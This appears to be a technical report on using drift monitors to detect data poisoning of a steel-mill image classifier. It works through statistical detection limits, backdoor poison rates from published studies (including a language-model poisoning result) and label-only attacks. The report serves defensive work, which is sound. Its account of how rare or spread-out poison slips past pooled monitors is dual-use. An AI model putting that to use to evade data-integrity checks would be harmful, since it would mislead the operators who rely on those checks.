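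Rabanser and colleagues also say that their approach is "not put forth as a defense against worst-case adversarial attacks". Many different pictures produce the same short list, so the pictures can change while the lists stay the same. They think this is very unlikely to happen by accident, but an attacker could cause it deliberately. When images had been altered to fool a classifier, the monitor detected the change 83% of the time with 1,000 images, averaged over the three shares. However, nobody had designed those alterations to evade the monitor.

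One alarm came from the standard MNIST training and test sets, which nobody had altered. The two sets do differ, partly because the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right, but the difference did not harm the classifier.

### A shift that performance figures missed

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested drift monitors on a real change in patient data. They used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 in a hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario, and a classifier for 14 findings. In March 2020, X-rays of patients with COVID-19 began to arrive, and fewer patients came in with other illnesses.

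The classifier's AUROC measures how reliably the classifier ranks X-rays with a finding above those without it. The average AUROC over the 14 findings stayed about the same through the first wave. A monitor that applied MMD to autoencoder codes and classifier outputs together detected the change, but with a delay. It compared 500 X-rays from one 30-day period with 500 from another, with a 30-day gap between the periods.

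It is debatable how much the performance figure failed to reflect. If the classifier ranked its 14 findings as well as before, the drift may have done little harm to its intended task. But an average can hide worse performance on one finding, and in a later experiment the scores for individual findings moved more than the averages did. The reference labels also came from a program that extracted them from radiologists' reports, so they might have drifted as well. Kore and colleagues recommend treating a drift alarm as a reason to re-evaluate the classifier, which is sensible.

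They then created artificial drifts by adding patients of one kind to windows of 4,000 X-rays. The combined monitor detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but patients aged 65 or over had to increase by 30% before it detected the change. They could not fully explain the difference. Sensitivity also depended on window size. With 4,000 X-rays, the monitor detected a 40% increase in male patients, but with 500 it detected none of the increases they tried. These results do not apply directly to steel, but they are a reason not to quote a single sensitivity figure for a monitor. A mill's monitor could detect a new alloy much sooner than a worn lens.

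### Where image drift detection stands in 2026

In recent evaluations, detection was fairly reliable when every new image had changed. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, including blur, noise and changes in brightness, and compared windows of 200 images. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) on principal components of the embeddings raised an alarm in 97% of the tests, and MMD on the classifier's outputs in 52%. On unaltered images, each monitor raised one or two false alarms in 30 tests, about as many as expected at a threshold of 0.05.

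This seems to contradict "Failing Loudly", where classifier outputs did best. This may be partly because Badea and colleagues used only five outputs, which mostly rose and fell together and so carried little more information than one number. They also used embeddings from a trained network, which "Failing Loudly" had not tested. The two classifiers in the main experiment were rather poor on these X-rays, but the gap also appeared in a follow-up with two better ones.

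Badea and colleagues also changed the embeddings in directions that have no effect on the classifier's outputs, and the embedding monitor raised an alarm in all six tests. In the follow-up, they made six changes that did affect the outputs. The embedding monitor missed all of them, while the output monitor detected the four larger ones. Since the classifier already produces these outputs, it makes sense for a mill to monitor them as well as the embeddings.

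In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) tested three free monitoring packages that a mill could install today. They trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and ran the packages on pictures from two others. The shift cut one classifier's accuracy from 98% to 84%. Detection generally improved as the windows grew from 16 to 64 pictures, and some tests did well even with 16. However, the results cover only shifted windows, so they give no false-alarm rate and can't distinguish a sensitive monitor from one that raises alarms all the time.

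Drift is still difficult to detect when only a small share of the images has changed. Pullu and colleagues reproduced part of "Failing Loudly" using raw pixels and random combinations of pixels, but not classifier outputs. When noise affected 10% of the images, Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on raw pixels typically needed 10,000 images to detect it. When 10% of the images were rotated, shifted or zoomed, none of the three methods they reproduced typically detected the change at any sample size they tried.

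A batch test doesn't identify which images have changed. *Drift Localization using Conformal Predictions* (2026) presents a method for finding them and reports that the method essentially solves the established image benchmarks. Those benchmarks were probably too easy, and the paper introduces a harder one with subtler drift.

### Which pictures belong in the reference window?

The survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) distinguishes several kinds of reference window. A fixed window keeps the same pictures until somebody resets it. A sliding window stays the same size but moves forward, so the mill might always compare this week's pictures with last week's. A growing window keeps its starting point and adds new pictures as they arrive. A model, such as an autoencoder trained on the stored pictures, can also take their place.

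The choice of reference window determines which changes the monitor can detect. If the lens on camera 7 wears slowly, a sliding window may never raise an alarm, because this week's pictures are almost as sharp as last week's. A fixed window would eventually show the difference. But after the mill installs a new lamp, a fixed window would raise an alarm every day until somebody replaced the reference pictures. A growing window would adapt slowly, since the old pictures would outnumber the new ones for months.

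With a sliding window, this week's pictures become next week's reference, including any poisoned ones that nobody noticed. A fixed window avoids this if its own pictures are clean. The mill could reasonably run both, using the fixed window to catch slow changes and the sliding one to catch sudden ones, and replace the fixed window only after somebody has found the cause of an alarm. *What Changed?* (2026) describes a monitor that resets its reference window automatically after each alarm. This is convenient when the change is harmless, but if poisoned pictures caused the alarm, they would become the new reference.

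The size of the current window involves a similar trade-off. A large window gives the test more evidence but takes longer to fill. If something goes wrong for only one day, that day's images may be a small part of a large window. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) describes the same trade-off for monitors that track a classifier's errors instead of its images.

### False alarms from testing every day

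At a threshold of 0.05, a test on unchanged data raises a false alarm one time in 20. Over 30 independent daily tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^30, or 79%. If the mill tests each of its 100 camera-and-class groups every day, it should expect five false alarms a day, and engineers would soon stop reading them.

Some monitors raise many more false alarms when batches are small. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with no drift. The population stability index, a popular measure that compares histograms against a fixed cut-off, raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 records and on 29 days with batches of 100. With batches of 300 or more, it raised none. Small batches produce uneven histograms by chance, and the cut-off isn't adjusted for this.

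Singh's experiment doesn't support the claim that a Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms from the other tests, because the paper's tables show identical counts with and without it. Even uncorrected, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised an alarm on fewer than one day in 30, although a threshold of 0.05 should produce one or two false alarms in 30 days. This may be because the daily batches came from the reference data itself.

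The Bonferroni correction works well for 100 groups tested on one day, where it lowers the threshold for each group to 0.0005. It is harder to apply over time because nobody knows how many tests there will be. The tests also overlap, so one odd batch can set off alarms for several days. If camera 7 takes 200 pictures a day, a window of its latest 1,000 shares 800 with the previous day's window. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) reports that standard corrections either are too strict for overlapping tests or fail to control false alarms, and instead sets the threshold by simulating the monitoring.

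Other tests are designed for repeated use. As Ackerman and colleagues explain, an ordinary test keeps its stated error rate only if the analyst fixes the number of images in advance and doesn't look at the results until all of them have been collected. They used change-point tests, which control the false-alarm rate at each step as the data arrive. The monitor in *What Changed?* works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true, the bets are no better than fair, and a starting stake of 1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how often anyone checks. In ten runs on each kind of artificial data stream, this monitor raised no false alarms, but it detected real changes about 20% later.

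The engineer can also set the threshold from the mill's own history by running the monitor on months without known problems and choosing a level that the results rarely exceeded. Pullu and colleagues did this for a fast version of MMD on the retailer's data. It raised an alarm on 3.2% of the batches without added drift and on 80.4% of those with strong drift. On the same data, Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests raised an alarm on every batch, because some columns held identification numbers and the reference rows covered only a narrow range of them. The mill would have the same problem if it included the file number or the time of day in its lists.

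For a plant, the number of false alarms per month is probably a more useful target than the chance of ever having one. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) proposes measures of this kind, which divide the expected number of errors by the expected monitoring time. Testing 100 groups daily takes about 3,000 tests a month, so if the mill can tolerate one false alarm a month, the threshold for each test should be 1/3,000, or about 0.0003. Overlap between tests doesn't change the expected number of false alarms, but it may make them come in clusters.

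To meet the stricter threshold with MMD, the program would have to shuffle the pictures at least 3,000 times per test, because the common choice of 999 shuffles cannot give a p-value below 0.001. For Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on ten classifier outputs, with 1,000 pictures in each window, the stricter threshold raises the gap needed for a significant result from about 0.08 to about 0.10.

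## How much poison must there be before a drift monitor reacts?

A drift monitor reacts to the share of poisoned images in its current window. If that share falls to a tenth of its value, the monitor needs about a hundred times as many images to detect the poisoning. A few hundred images can be enough when 10% are poisoned. At the mill's overall rate of 0.05%, the monitor would need windows of nearly 15 million images, but the whole collection holds only one million. Comparing one camera and one class at a time reduces the required window to a few thousand images. The window sizes below are this report's own calculations unless a source is named.

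### The dilution limit

Suppose the reference window is clean and its images follow a distribution P. A share ε of the current window is poisoned, and the poisoned images follow another distribution R. The current window as a whole then follows the mixture

(1 − ε)P + εR.

Take one feature, such as brightness, and any level t. Let F_P(t) be the share of clean images at or below that level and F_R(t) the share of poisoned ones. In the current window, the share at or below t is (1 − ε)F_P(t) + εF_R(t). Subtracting the reference window's share, F_P(t), leaves a gap of

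ε(F_R(t) − F_P(t)).

Both shares lie between 0 and 1, so the gap cannot exceed ε, however strange the poisoned images are. If 1% of the images were pure white, the share at or below any brightness level would move by at most one percentage point.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raises an alarm when the largest gap exceeds a threshold. With n images in each window and a false-alarm chance of α per test, the usual threshold is √(ln(2/α)/n). Setting it equal to ε gives

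n ≈ ln(2/α)/ε².

At α = 0.05, this window size is about 3.7/ε² images. Only poison that lies completely outside the clean range causes a gap as large as ε, and the monitor then has at least an even chance of raising an alarm with that many images. Poison that overlaps with the clean images causes a smaller gap. If brightness follows a normal distribution and the poisoned images are two standard deviations brighter on average, the largest gap is 0.68ε, and the monitor needs about twice as many images for an even chance of an alarm.

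A Bonferroni correction for testing 32 features replaces α with α/32, which roughly doubles the required number. The table's last two columns are for a test on averages, explained below.

| Share poisoned | Kolmogorov–Smirnov, one feature | Kolmogorov–Smirnov, 32 features | Averages, poison 1 standard deviation away | Averages, poison 3 standard deviations away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 370 | 720 | 1,600 | 180 |
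| 5% | 1,480 | 2,860 | 6,400 | 710 |
| 1% | 37,000 | 72,000 | 160,000 | 18,000 |
| 0.1% | 3.7 million | 7.2 million | 16 million | 1.8 million |
| 0.05% | 14.8 million | 28.6 million | 64 million | 7.1 million |

Detecting real alterations usually takes more images than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov columns suggest. With ten classifier outputs and 10% of the images altered, the formula gives about 600 images, but Rabanser and colleagues still missed a third of such shifts with 10,000. With 10,000 images, and averaged over all the shares of altered images they tried, their best monitor detected the strongest added noise in every run but the faintest in only 10% of runs.

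### Poison that lies far from the clean images

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test counts how many images lie beyond a level but ignores how far beyond it they lie. A test on averages does use the distance. If the poisoned images lie Δ standard deviations from the clean ones on some feature, they move the window's average by εΔ standard deviations. For an 80% chance of an alarm at α = 0.05, the standard approximation is

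n ≈ 16/(εΔ)²,

where 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up. Tripling the distance therefore cuts the required window to a ninth. The formula ignores the extra spread that poisoned images add, so the true requirement is somewhat higher when Δ is large.

Rare poison is hard for a drift monitor to detect, even when it is very conspicuous. If 0.05% of images were poisoned and lay 20 standard deviations from the others on one feature, the monitor would still need about 160,000 images per window to detect them. But an engineer could find such extreme images individually by sorting on that feature.

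Spread is also worth testing, because poisoned images far from the clean ones change it more than they change the average. If 5% of the images are poisoned and lie five standard deviations from the clean average, the average moves by a quarter of a standard deviation, while the variance more than doubles. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) reports measurements of both effects in a network's embeddings, with backdoored planes labelled as birds and backdoored cars labelled as cats. The poisoned images considerably increased the spread along the main directions of variation.

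The dilution limit applies to tests that compare whole windows. A detector that could recognise every poisoned image would need only one of them in its sample, which by the rule of three takes about 6,000 images in the mill. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, use the same mixture to derive a limit for all detectors. They average a detector's false-alarm and miss rates and prove that this error is at least

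1/2 − (εn/2) × TV(P, R),

where TV is a distance between distributions that runs from 0 for identical ones to 1 for ones that never overlap. With 1,000 pictures from the mill's whole collection, εn is 0.5, so any detector would be wrong at least 25% of the time, even if it had exact descriptions of both the clean and the poisoned images.

A real monitor has no description of the poison. Pichler and colleagues also prove that, if the number of possible images is unlimited, no detector without such a description can work against every backdoor. For each such detector, there is some combination of clean data and backdoor on which it does no better than guessing. They stress that detection can still succeed in specific cases, so it is worth asking which kinds of poisoning a monitor covers before buying it.

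### What grouping does in the mill

All 500 poisoned pictures carry the label "scratches" and come from camera 7. The table shows how large the current window must be for a drift monitor using one feature to react under different groupings. The last column corrects for testing every group of that kind.

| Pictures compared | Poison rate | Pictures in the group | Needed per window | Needed after correction |
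|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole collection | 0.05% | 1,000,000 | 14.8 million | 14.8 million |
| Camera 7, all classes | 0.5% | 100,000 | 148,000 | 240,000 |
| "Scratches", all cameras | 0.5% | 100,000 | 148,000 | 240,000 |
| Camera 7, "scratches" | 5% | 10,000 | 1,480 | 3,300 |

Only sorting by both camera and class works, because the groups formed by either one alone contain fewer pictures than the test needs. With 32 features as well as 100 groups, the test needs more pictures, about 4,700, and the combined group still has enough.

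Some backdoor research already groups data by class. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) describes a detector that treats an affected class as a mixture of two subgroups and compares them with a version of maximum mean discrepancy suited to small, unequal samples. The detector works on embeddings from a trained model, so a batch of new images is not enough on its own. Grouping by class helps here for the same reason it helps in drift monitoring, because a subgroup that is negligible in the whole dataset can be a substantial part of one class.

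The reference window must come from before the poisoning or from pictures that somebody has verified. If an engineer split the group's 10,000 pictures at random into two windows, each would be 5% poisoned and the monitor would have no difference to detect. Detection also depends on the poisoned share of the current window, which may be much higher than that of the whole group. If all 500 poisoned pictures arrived among 1,000 consecutive ones from camera 7 labelled "scratches", half of that batch would be poisoned, and in the best case 33 pictures per window would be enough to detect the change, even after correcting for 100 groups. This is a good reason to run the monitor on each delivery as well as on the accumulated group.

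Grouping does not help if the poison is spread evenly. With five poisoned pictures in each of the 100 groups, every group has a poison rate of 0.05%. Detecting the poison in any one group would then take as many pictures as detecting it in the whole collection, or more after correcting for multiple tests.

Groups can also be too small for the monitor to detect a low level of poisoning. Solving the formula for ε gives the smallest poisoned share that can be detected in a window of n pictures, which is about √(8.3/n) after correction for 100 groups. For 10,000 pictures it is 2.9%, or about 290 poisoned pictures. For a rare defect with only 200 pictures, it is 20%. Real mills have many such defects, and merging them into a larger group raises n but dilutes any poison that affects only one of them.

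### Poison rates that were enough in experiments

Some attacks work at poisoning rates far below what a pooled monitor can detect. *Checkerboard* (2026) reports a clean-label backdoor that succeeded up to 95.72% of the time on CIFAR-10 with 20 poisoned images, and one that succeeded over 83% of the time on IN-100, a larger set of photographs, with 520. Esfandiari and colleagues poisoned 0.01% of the images using backdoors with changed labels, which succeeded 97.57% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 87.77% of the time on a set of traffic signs. Accuracy on clean images stayed within about one percentage point of the unpoisoned models' accuracy.

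*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested much higher rates, with 5% to 20% of the data poisoned, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small clothing pictures. Backdoors succeeded at least 96.67% of the time, and clean accuracy fell by at most 3.3 percentage points. Schwarzschild and colleagues obtained much lower success rates in 2021, when they compared six clean-label attacks under the same conditions and limited how far each pixel could change.

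| Experiment | Images | Kind of poisoning | Poisoned | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Checkerboard* | CIFAR-10 | Clean-label backdoor | 20 images (0.04%) | Up to 95.72% |
| *Checkerboard* | IN-100 | Clean-label backdoor | 520 images (0.4%) | Over 83% |
| Esfandiari and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Backdoor, changed labels | 0.01% in each training pass | 97.57% |
| Esfandiari and colleagues | Traffic signs | Backdoor, changed labels | 0.01% in each training pass | 87.77% |
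| *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | Backdoor | 5% to 20% | 96.67% to 100% |
| Schwarzschild and colleagues | CIFAR-10, training from scratch | Six clean-label attacks | 500 images (1%) | 0.67% to 26% |

Esfandiari and colleagues poisoned a new random selection of images in every pass through the training data, so their rates understate how much of the set was poisoned overall. On CIFAR-10, 0.01% is five images per pass, but over 200 passes the model could have seen up to 1,000 different poisoned images, or 2% of the set. An attacker who altered a stored dataset only once would probably need a rate higher than 0.01%.

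The 20 poisoned images on CIFAR-10 are harder for a drift monitor to detect. In a pooled comparison, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs about 23 million images to detect a 0.04% share of poison, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Even if all 20 belonged to one class of 5,000, they would make up 0.4% of it, and the test would need about 230,000 images. Grouping the images by class therefore would not make the poison detectable either.

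The 520 images might be easier to find if they all belonged to one of 100 equal classes, because they would make up 40% of that class. The monitor would then detect poison completely outside the clean range with about 25 images per window. But clean-label alterations are slight, so many features would barely change, and the monitor could need far more than 25.

### Does the number or the share matter more?

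Whether the monitor raises an alarm depends on both the number of poisoned images and their share of the window. If k = εn is the number of poisoned images in a window of n images, the formula implies that an alarm requires k to be at least about √(3.7n). That is 61 poisoned images in a window of 1,000 and 1,920 in a window of a million. The number needed grows with the square root of the window size, so the share needed shrinks as the window grows.

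The evidence is mixed on whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned samples or their share of the training set. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poison rate at 1% while they changed the size of the training set, and the attacks' success rates followed no consistent trend. They concluded that the percentage alone is a poor measure for comparing attacks. In language models, success seems to depend on the number. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the larger models trained on much more clean text. It is too early to assume the same for a steel classifier.

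Theory doesn't settle the question either. According to *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025), some earlier guarantees for backdoors are tight only when poisoned samples make up a large share of the training set. Another requires only a constant number of poisoned samples, but that number can be very large.

In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) exactly solve a simple model of how a backdoor attack depends on the share of poisoned images and the strength of the trigger, meaning how far it moves an image. An attacker who poisons a hundredth as many images needs a trigger ten times stronger if the model's features are fixed in advance, but only about three times stronger if the model learns its own features, as modern networks do. To first order, accuracy on clean images does not change in either case. In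 their experiments on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks that learn features also needed a weaker trigger at every share.

We can combine this with the formula for averages to estimate how large a window the monitor needs, assuming it measures exactly the feature that the trigger changes. When the share of poisoned images falls to a hundredth of its previous value, the window must be 100 times as large for a model with fixed features and 1,000 times as large for a model that learns its features. It would have to be 10,000 times as large if the trigger did not need to become stronger as poison became rarer. The stronger trigger makes rare poison somewhat more conspicuous, but not by enough to make up for its rarity.

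A cautious mill would assume that an attack's strength depends on the number of poisoned pictures rather than their share of the data. On that assumption, adding clean pictures would not weaken an attack that uses 500 poisoned ones, and it would make those 500 harder to find in a pooled comparison.

### Poison that changes only the labels

A test that ignores labels cannot detect label poisoning, however large its windows are. Attackers can also install backdoors by changing only labels, as *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes. At a 2% poison rate, most of the researchers' generated test pictures failed to activate the backdoor, but natural pictures containing the trigger still had a high chance of activating it. In *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used features already in the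 pictures as triggers, and clean accuracy fell by less than 1%.

Counting labels across the whole collection is a poor way to detect poisoning. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) calls this check ineffective because clean training sets already have very unequal numbers of images per label. In the mill, 500 inclusions relabelled as "scratches" would raise the count for that class by about half a percent, and a slightly worse batch of steel could raise it just as much.

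Counting labels among similar pictures is more promising. The engineer first computes embeddings with a network that has not been trained on the new pictures, since a network trained on false labels may have learned to place those pictures with their false class. The engineer then clusters the reference pictures by their embeddings and assigns each new picture to the nearest cluster. Within each cluster, a chi-squared test compares the label counts in the reference and current windows. The test can use recorded labels as well as predicted classes.

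Suppose one cluster holds the pictures of inclusions from camera 7, with about 10,000 labelled correctly and 500 labelled "scratches". The false labels then make up 4.8% of the cluster. A clean reference window of 250 pictures might contain no "scratches" labels, while a current window of 250 would contain about 12. The chi-squared approximation is unreliable for such small counts, but an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.0004, low enough for an alarm even after correcting for 100 clusters. Comparing image features within the "scratches" group took 3,300 pictures.

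The test has this advantage because that label rarely appears in a clean cluster. If honest labellers already called 5% of these inclusions "scratches", the test would need about 1,200 pictures per window for an 80% chance of an alarm. If the embedding put inclusions and scratches in one cluster, the test would need about 15,000. The method also depends on false labels being concentrated, because an attacker who spread them over many kinds of picture would change each cluster only slightly.

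A worse batch of steel should not trigger this test, because it adds pictures to the cluster without changing how people label them. Clean-label poisoning should not trigger it either, because its labels are correct.

### Tests on poisoned data

A search of preprints up to October 2026 found no experiment that ran a drift monitor on a partly poisoned stream of newly collected images and reported how often the monitor raised an alarm. The window sizes in this section are therefore predictions from statistical theory.

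The closest experiment, described in *Online AutoML* (2026), used network traffic from internet-connected devices. A drift detector monitored a classifier's predictions while the researchers poisoned the classifier's training data. When they flipped labels, the detector's alarms did not clearly coincide with the altered samples, and the paper warns against treating drift as proof of poisoning. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) found that attacks designed for malware classifiers affect drift detectors differently, which is another reason not to infer how a drift detector will react from results on classifiers.

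Esfandiari and colleagues argue that tracking concept drift does not directly address poisoning, because many attacks leave a model's validation performance unchanged. This is a strong objection to monitors that track accuracy, but it applies less to monitors that compare images or labels, which can detect a change in the data before anyone trains a model on it.

A mill can measure its own monitor's sensitivity without waiting for a published test. If the monitor compares images, an engineer would copy a clean window of data, alter a known share of the images, and raise that share until the monitor reacts. If the monitor checks labels within clusters, the engineer would change labels instead. Repeating this for each camera and class would show which groups are too small for the monitor to protect.

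## Can a drift alarm be told apart from ordinary change?

A drift alarm alone doesn't show whether somebody has poisoned the data. The speed of the change is a weak clue, because harmless changes are often sudden and an attacker can add poisoned images gradually. To find the cause, an engineer has to identify the images that triggered the alarm and work out what they have in common.

### The slow-versus-abrupt rule

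In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK issued guidance on securing AI data (NSA, 2025). The agencies consider ordinary drift the more likely cause if a system's data or performance changes slowly, and an attack more likely if the change is abrupt and dramatic. They reason that attackers often want to manipulate a model quickly and significantly, whereas drift usually begins with small losses of performance that build up.

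Some of the agencies' examples of drift don't fit this rule, such as a data pipeline that switches from miles to kilometres, which would change every value overnight, or a company merger that alters who uses which files. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) mentions a sensor that suddenly breaks, and *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) lists abrupt drift as a normal type. At the mill, a new lamp over camera 7 or a new steel grade would change the pictures within minutes.

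The rule can also miss an attack. If poisoned pictures reach the mill a few at a time over a year, they cause no abrupt change. The agencies recommend watching accuracy and performance for signs of attack, but a backdoor can leave both almost unchanged until its trigger appears.

Even if most attacks were abrupt, most abrupt alarms could still be harmless. Suppose ordinary changes set off 20 alarms a year at the mill, half of them abrupt, and an attack sets off one alarm every ten years, with a 90% chance of being abrupt. Any alarm then has about a 1 in 200 chance of coming from an attack. The chance is about 1 in 110 for an abrupt alarm and 1 in 1,000 for a slow one. These rates are invented, but an abrupt alarm will be weak evidence of an attack at any plant where people often change lamps, products and settings.

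AWS gives more cautious advice in *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats*. It recommends monitoring training data for drift because departures from the usual pattern can be early signs of tampering. This advice applies to changes of any speed and only gives an engineer a reason to investigate. It is the better starting point for a mill, although it doesn't help the engineer decide what caused the alarm.

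An alarm can also matter when there has been no attack. A classifier that misgrades steel because of a worn lens still needs attention. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from CISA and its partners for operators of industrial systems, names drift in process models as a risk in its own right.

### Alarms and poisoning in network traffic

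*Online AutoML*, published in October 2026, shows that drift alarms and poisoning can be only loosely connected. The researchers used IoTID20, a network traffic dataset, so their results don't apply directly to images. They trained five classifiers that update with every new record, and poisoned from 0% to 100% of the training data in steps of 20%. In some runs they gave records random wrong labels, and in others they added random noise to the features without changing the labels. They also trained a second version of each classifier with extra altered examples, as a defence.

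They tried three drift detectors and focused on the one that raised the most alarms, the Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM). EDDM measures the number of records between a classifier's mistakes. If a classifier used to make one mistake in every 50 records and now makes one in every 20, EDDM raises an alarm. Unlike a monitor that compares images, it needs labels to identify mistakes. According to Korycki and Krawczyk, EDDM reacts well to slow changes but is less sensitive to sudden ones.

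The table shows how many alarms EDDM raised for the five classifiers without the defence.

| Classifier | No false labels | 40% false labels | All labels false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding tree | 13 | 13 | 10 |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | 13 | 13 | 10 |
| Adaptive random forest | 13 | 3 | 10 |
| Leveraging bagging | 0 | 15 | 10 |
| Streaming random patches | 2 | 5 | 7 |

For three of the five classifiers, EDDM raised more alarms on clean data than when every label was false. None of the alarms in the false-label runs coincided with a poisoned record. The researchers list six noise runs in which only one alarm did, and one of those runs had 24 alarms in total.

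The paper doesn't define these matches precisely, so it is hard to know what they mean. The researchers report no matches when every training label was false, even though any alarm during training must then have coincided with a false label. They probably ran EDDM on separate, unpoisoned test records. If so, we can learn little from the lack of matches about whether poisoning sets off alarms.

Both Hoeffding trees had an accuracy of 94.2% with clean labels and with 40% false ones, and their other scores exactly match those of a classifier that gives every record the most common label. EDDM raised 13 alarms in every tabulated run with those scores, and 10 in every run where the scores matched a classifier that always chose the rare label. When a classifier always gives the same label, its mistakes depend only on the order in which the two kinds of traffic arrive, so these alarms probably reflected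 the traffic and not the poison. The researchers used one dataset and left repeated runs to future work.

### Detectors designed with poisoning in mind

Korycki and Krawczyk tried to build a detector that responds to genuine drift but not to poisoning. They expect genuine drift to become increasingly common as new data arrive, while an attack may come in bursts and usually affects a small share of the examples. A new lamp, for instance, changes every later picture from its camera. The share of examples affected seems a better guide than speed, but it isn't reliable either, since a new kind of defect may also appear in only a few pictures.

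Poisoned data can appear as scattered corrupted examples or as larger groups that look like a consistent new pattern. Scattered examples can slow a classifier's adaptation to a genuine change. A consistent false pattern can do more damage because it can also set off a false alarm and lead the system to retrain on the poisoned data.

Their detector is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct recent examples and their labels from a compressed form. It signals drift when the trend in its reconstruction errors changes. To limit the influence of poisoned data, training gives less weight to examples with extreme errors and screens out feature values that look corrupted.

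Korycki and Krawczyk tested their detector on 12 data streams, none of them images. Six were artificial, and the other six covered protein structure, particle physics, laboratory sensors and network attacks. They had to add the poison themselves because no real examples were available. In one experiment they gave 5% to 25% of the examples false labels, and in another they inserted between 10 and 100 false patterns of 250 examples each. Their detector had a better robustness score than five others, including EDDM, on all 12 streams in both experiments. The score's formula measures a loss, so lower should be better, but they treat higher as better. The ranking is therefore more useful than the exact values.

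The experiments measured how accurate a classifier remained when it used each detector to decide when to adapt, but not how often the new detector correctly identified a change as an attack. A mill that installed it might have a more robust classifier but would get no warning of tampering with the data. The lowest rate of false labels in the experiments, 5% of the whole stream, is also 100 times the mill's overall poison rate.

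Korycki and Krawczyk's paper appeared in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2023. *Online AutoML* still used three older detectors in 2026, so the newer detector has apparently not become standard.

Another approach is to combine several monitors. *StreamToxWatch* (Begoli, 2023) proposes a system called ToxWatch that monitors incoming data, drift and model performance together. Begoli designed it for systems that learn continuously from several streams, where normal behaviour keeps changing, and presented it at a conference as an early-stage architecture. The abstract contains no test results, and a search in October 2026 found no later evaluation.

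Combining the monitors still makes sense because each can rule out some explanations. If camera 7's pictures have changed but the classifier grades verified pictures as accurately as before, the change may be harmless. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes a similar combination for software that moderates toxic comments. It warns that a detectable shift doesn't always make a system less safe, and that overall measures can hide changes in a small part of the data. Although that work was not looking for poisoning, the second warning is another reason for the mill to monitor each camera and class separately.

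Better detectors won't remove the problem completely. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025) proved in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* that many common drift detectors never raise an alarm for some real changes. Yang and colleagues found in a study of malware detection that poisoning can affect both a classifier and its drift detector.

### When poisoned data changes the monitor or the training set

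A sliding reference window can take in poisoned pictures that nobody noticed, and the formula for the gap between windows shows how much this weakens the monitor. Suppose a share δ of the reference window is poisoned, along with a share ε of the current window, and the poison is of the same kind. For any feature, the current window's share of images at or below level t, minus the reference window's share, is then

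(ε − δ)(F_R(t) − F_P(t)),

where, as before, F_P(t) is the share of clean images at or below level t and F_R(t) is the share of poisoned ones. If 5% of the current window is poisoned and the reference window is clean, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs at least 1,480 images per window. If 4% of the reference window is poisoned too, the largest possible gap falls to one percentage point and the test needs 37,000. If both shares are 5%, no number of images is enough.

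If the reference window still contains poisoned pictures, the monitor may raise an alarm when the poisoning stops, because the new pictures differ from the reference. An engineer could then suspect the clean pictures.

A fixed reference window of verified pictures avoids both problems. When the mill replaces the window, engineers should keep the old pictures so they can repeat the comparison if they later doubt the new ones.

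Retraining on the most drifted images creates a different problem, because it gives unusual submissions extra weight in training. The policy is appealing because a classifier is most likely to be wrong about images unlike those it has seen. Yang and colleagues describe it for malware classifiers, which need regular updates as malware changes.

Suppose the mill collects 60,000 pictures in a month, 60 of them poisoned, and adds only the 3,000 most drifted ones to its training set. The poisoned pictures make up 0.1% of the collection. If the program selects all 60 because they look unusual, they make up 2% of the pictures added, a share 20 times as large.

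The same selection makes those 60 pictures easier to find if somebody inspects it, because checking 3,000 pictures takes far less time than checking 60,000. Inspection still takes expert time, however, and Korycki and Krawczyk point out that an attack can waste a limited labelling budget by producing examples that seem worth labelling. A mill could use drift scores to choose pictures for inspection, then train on the approved ones and a random sample of the month's other pictures.

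Suspicious pictures should go into quarantine, a separate store that the training script cannot read. The NSA and its partners recommend not storing suspicious data at all when an organisation takes in a dataset. That may be reasonable for a download from an unknown source, but at the mill it would destroy evidence and might discard the first pictures of a new steel grade, which the classifier needs.

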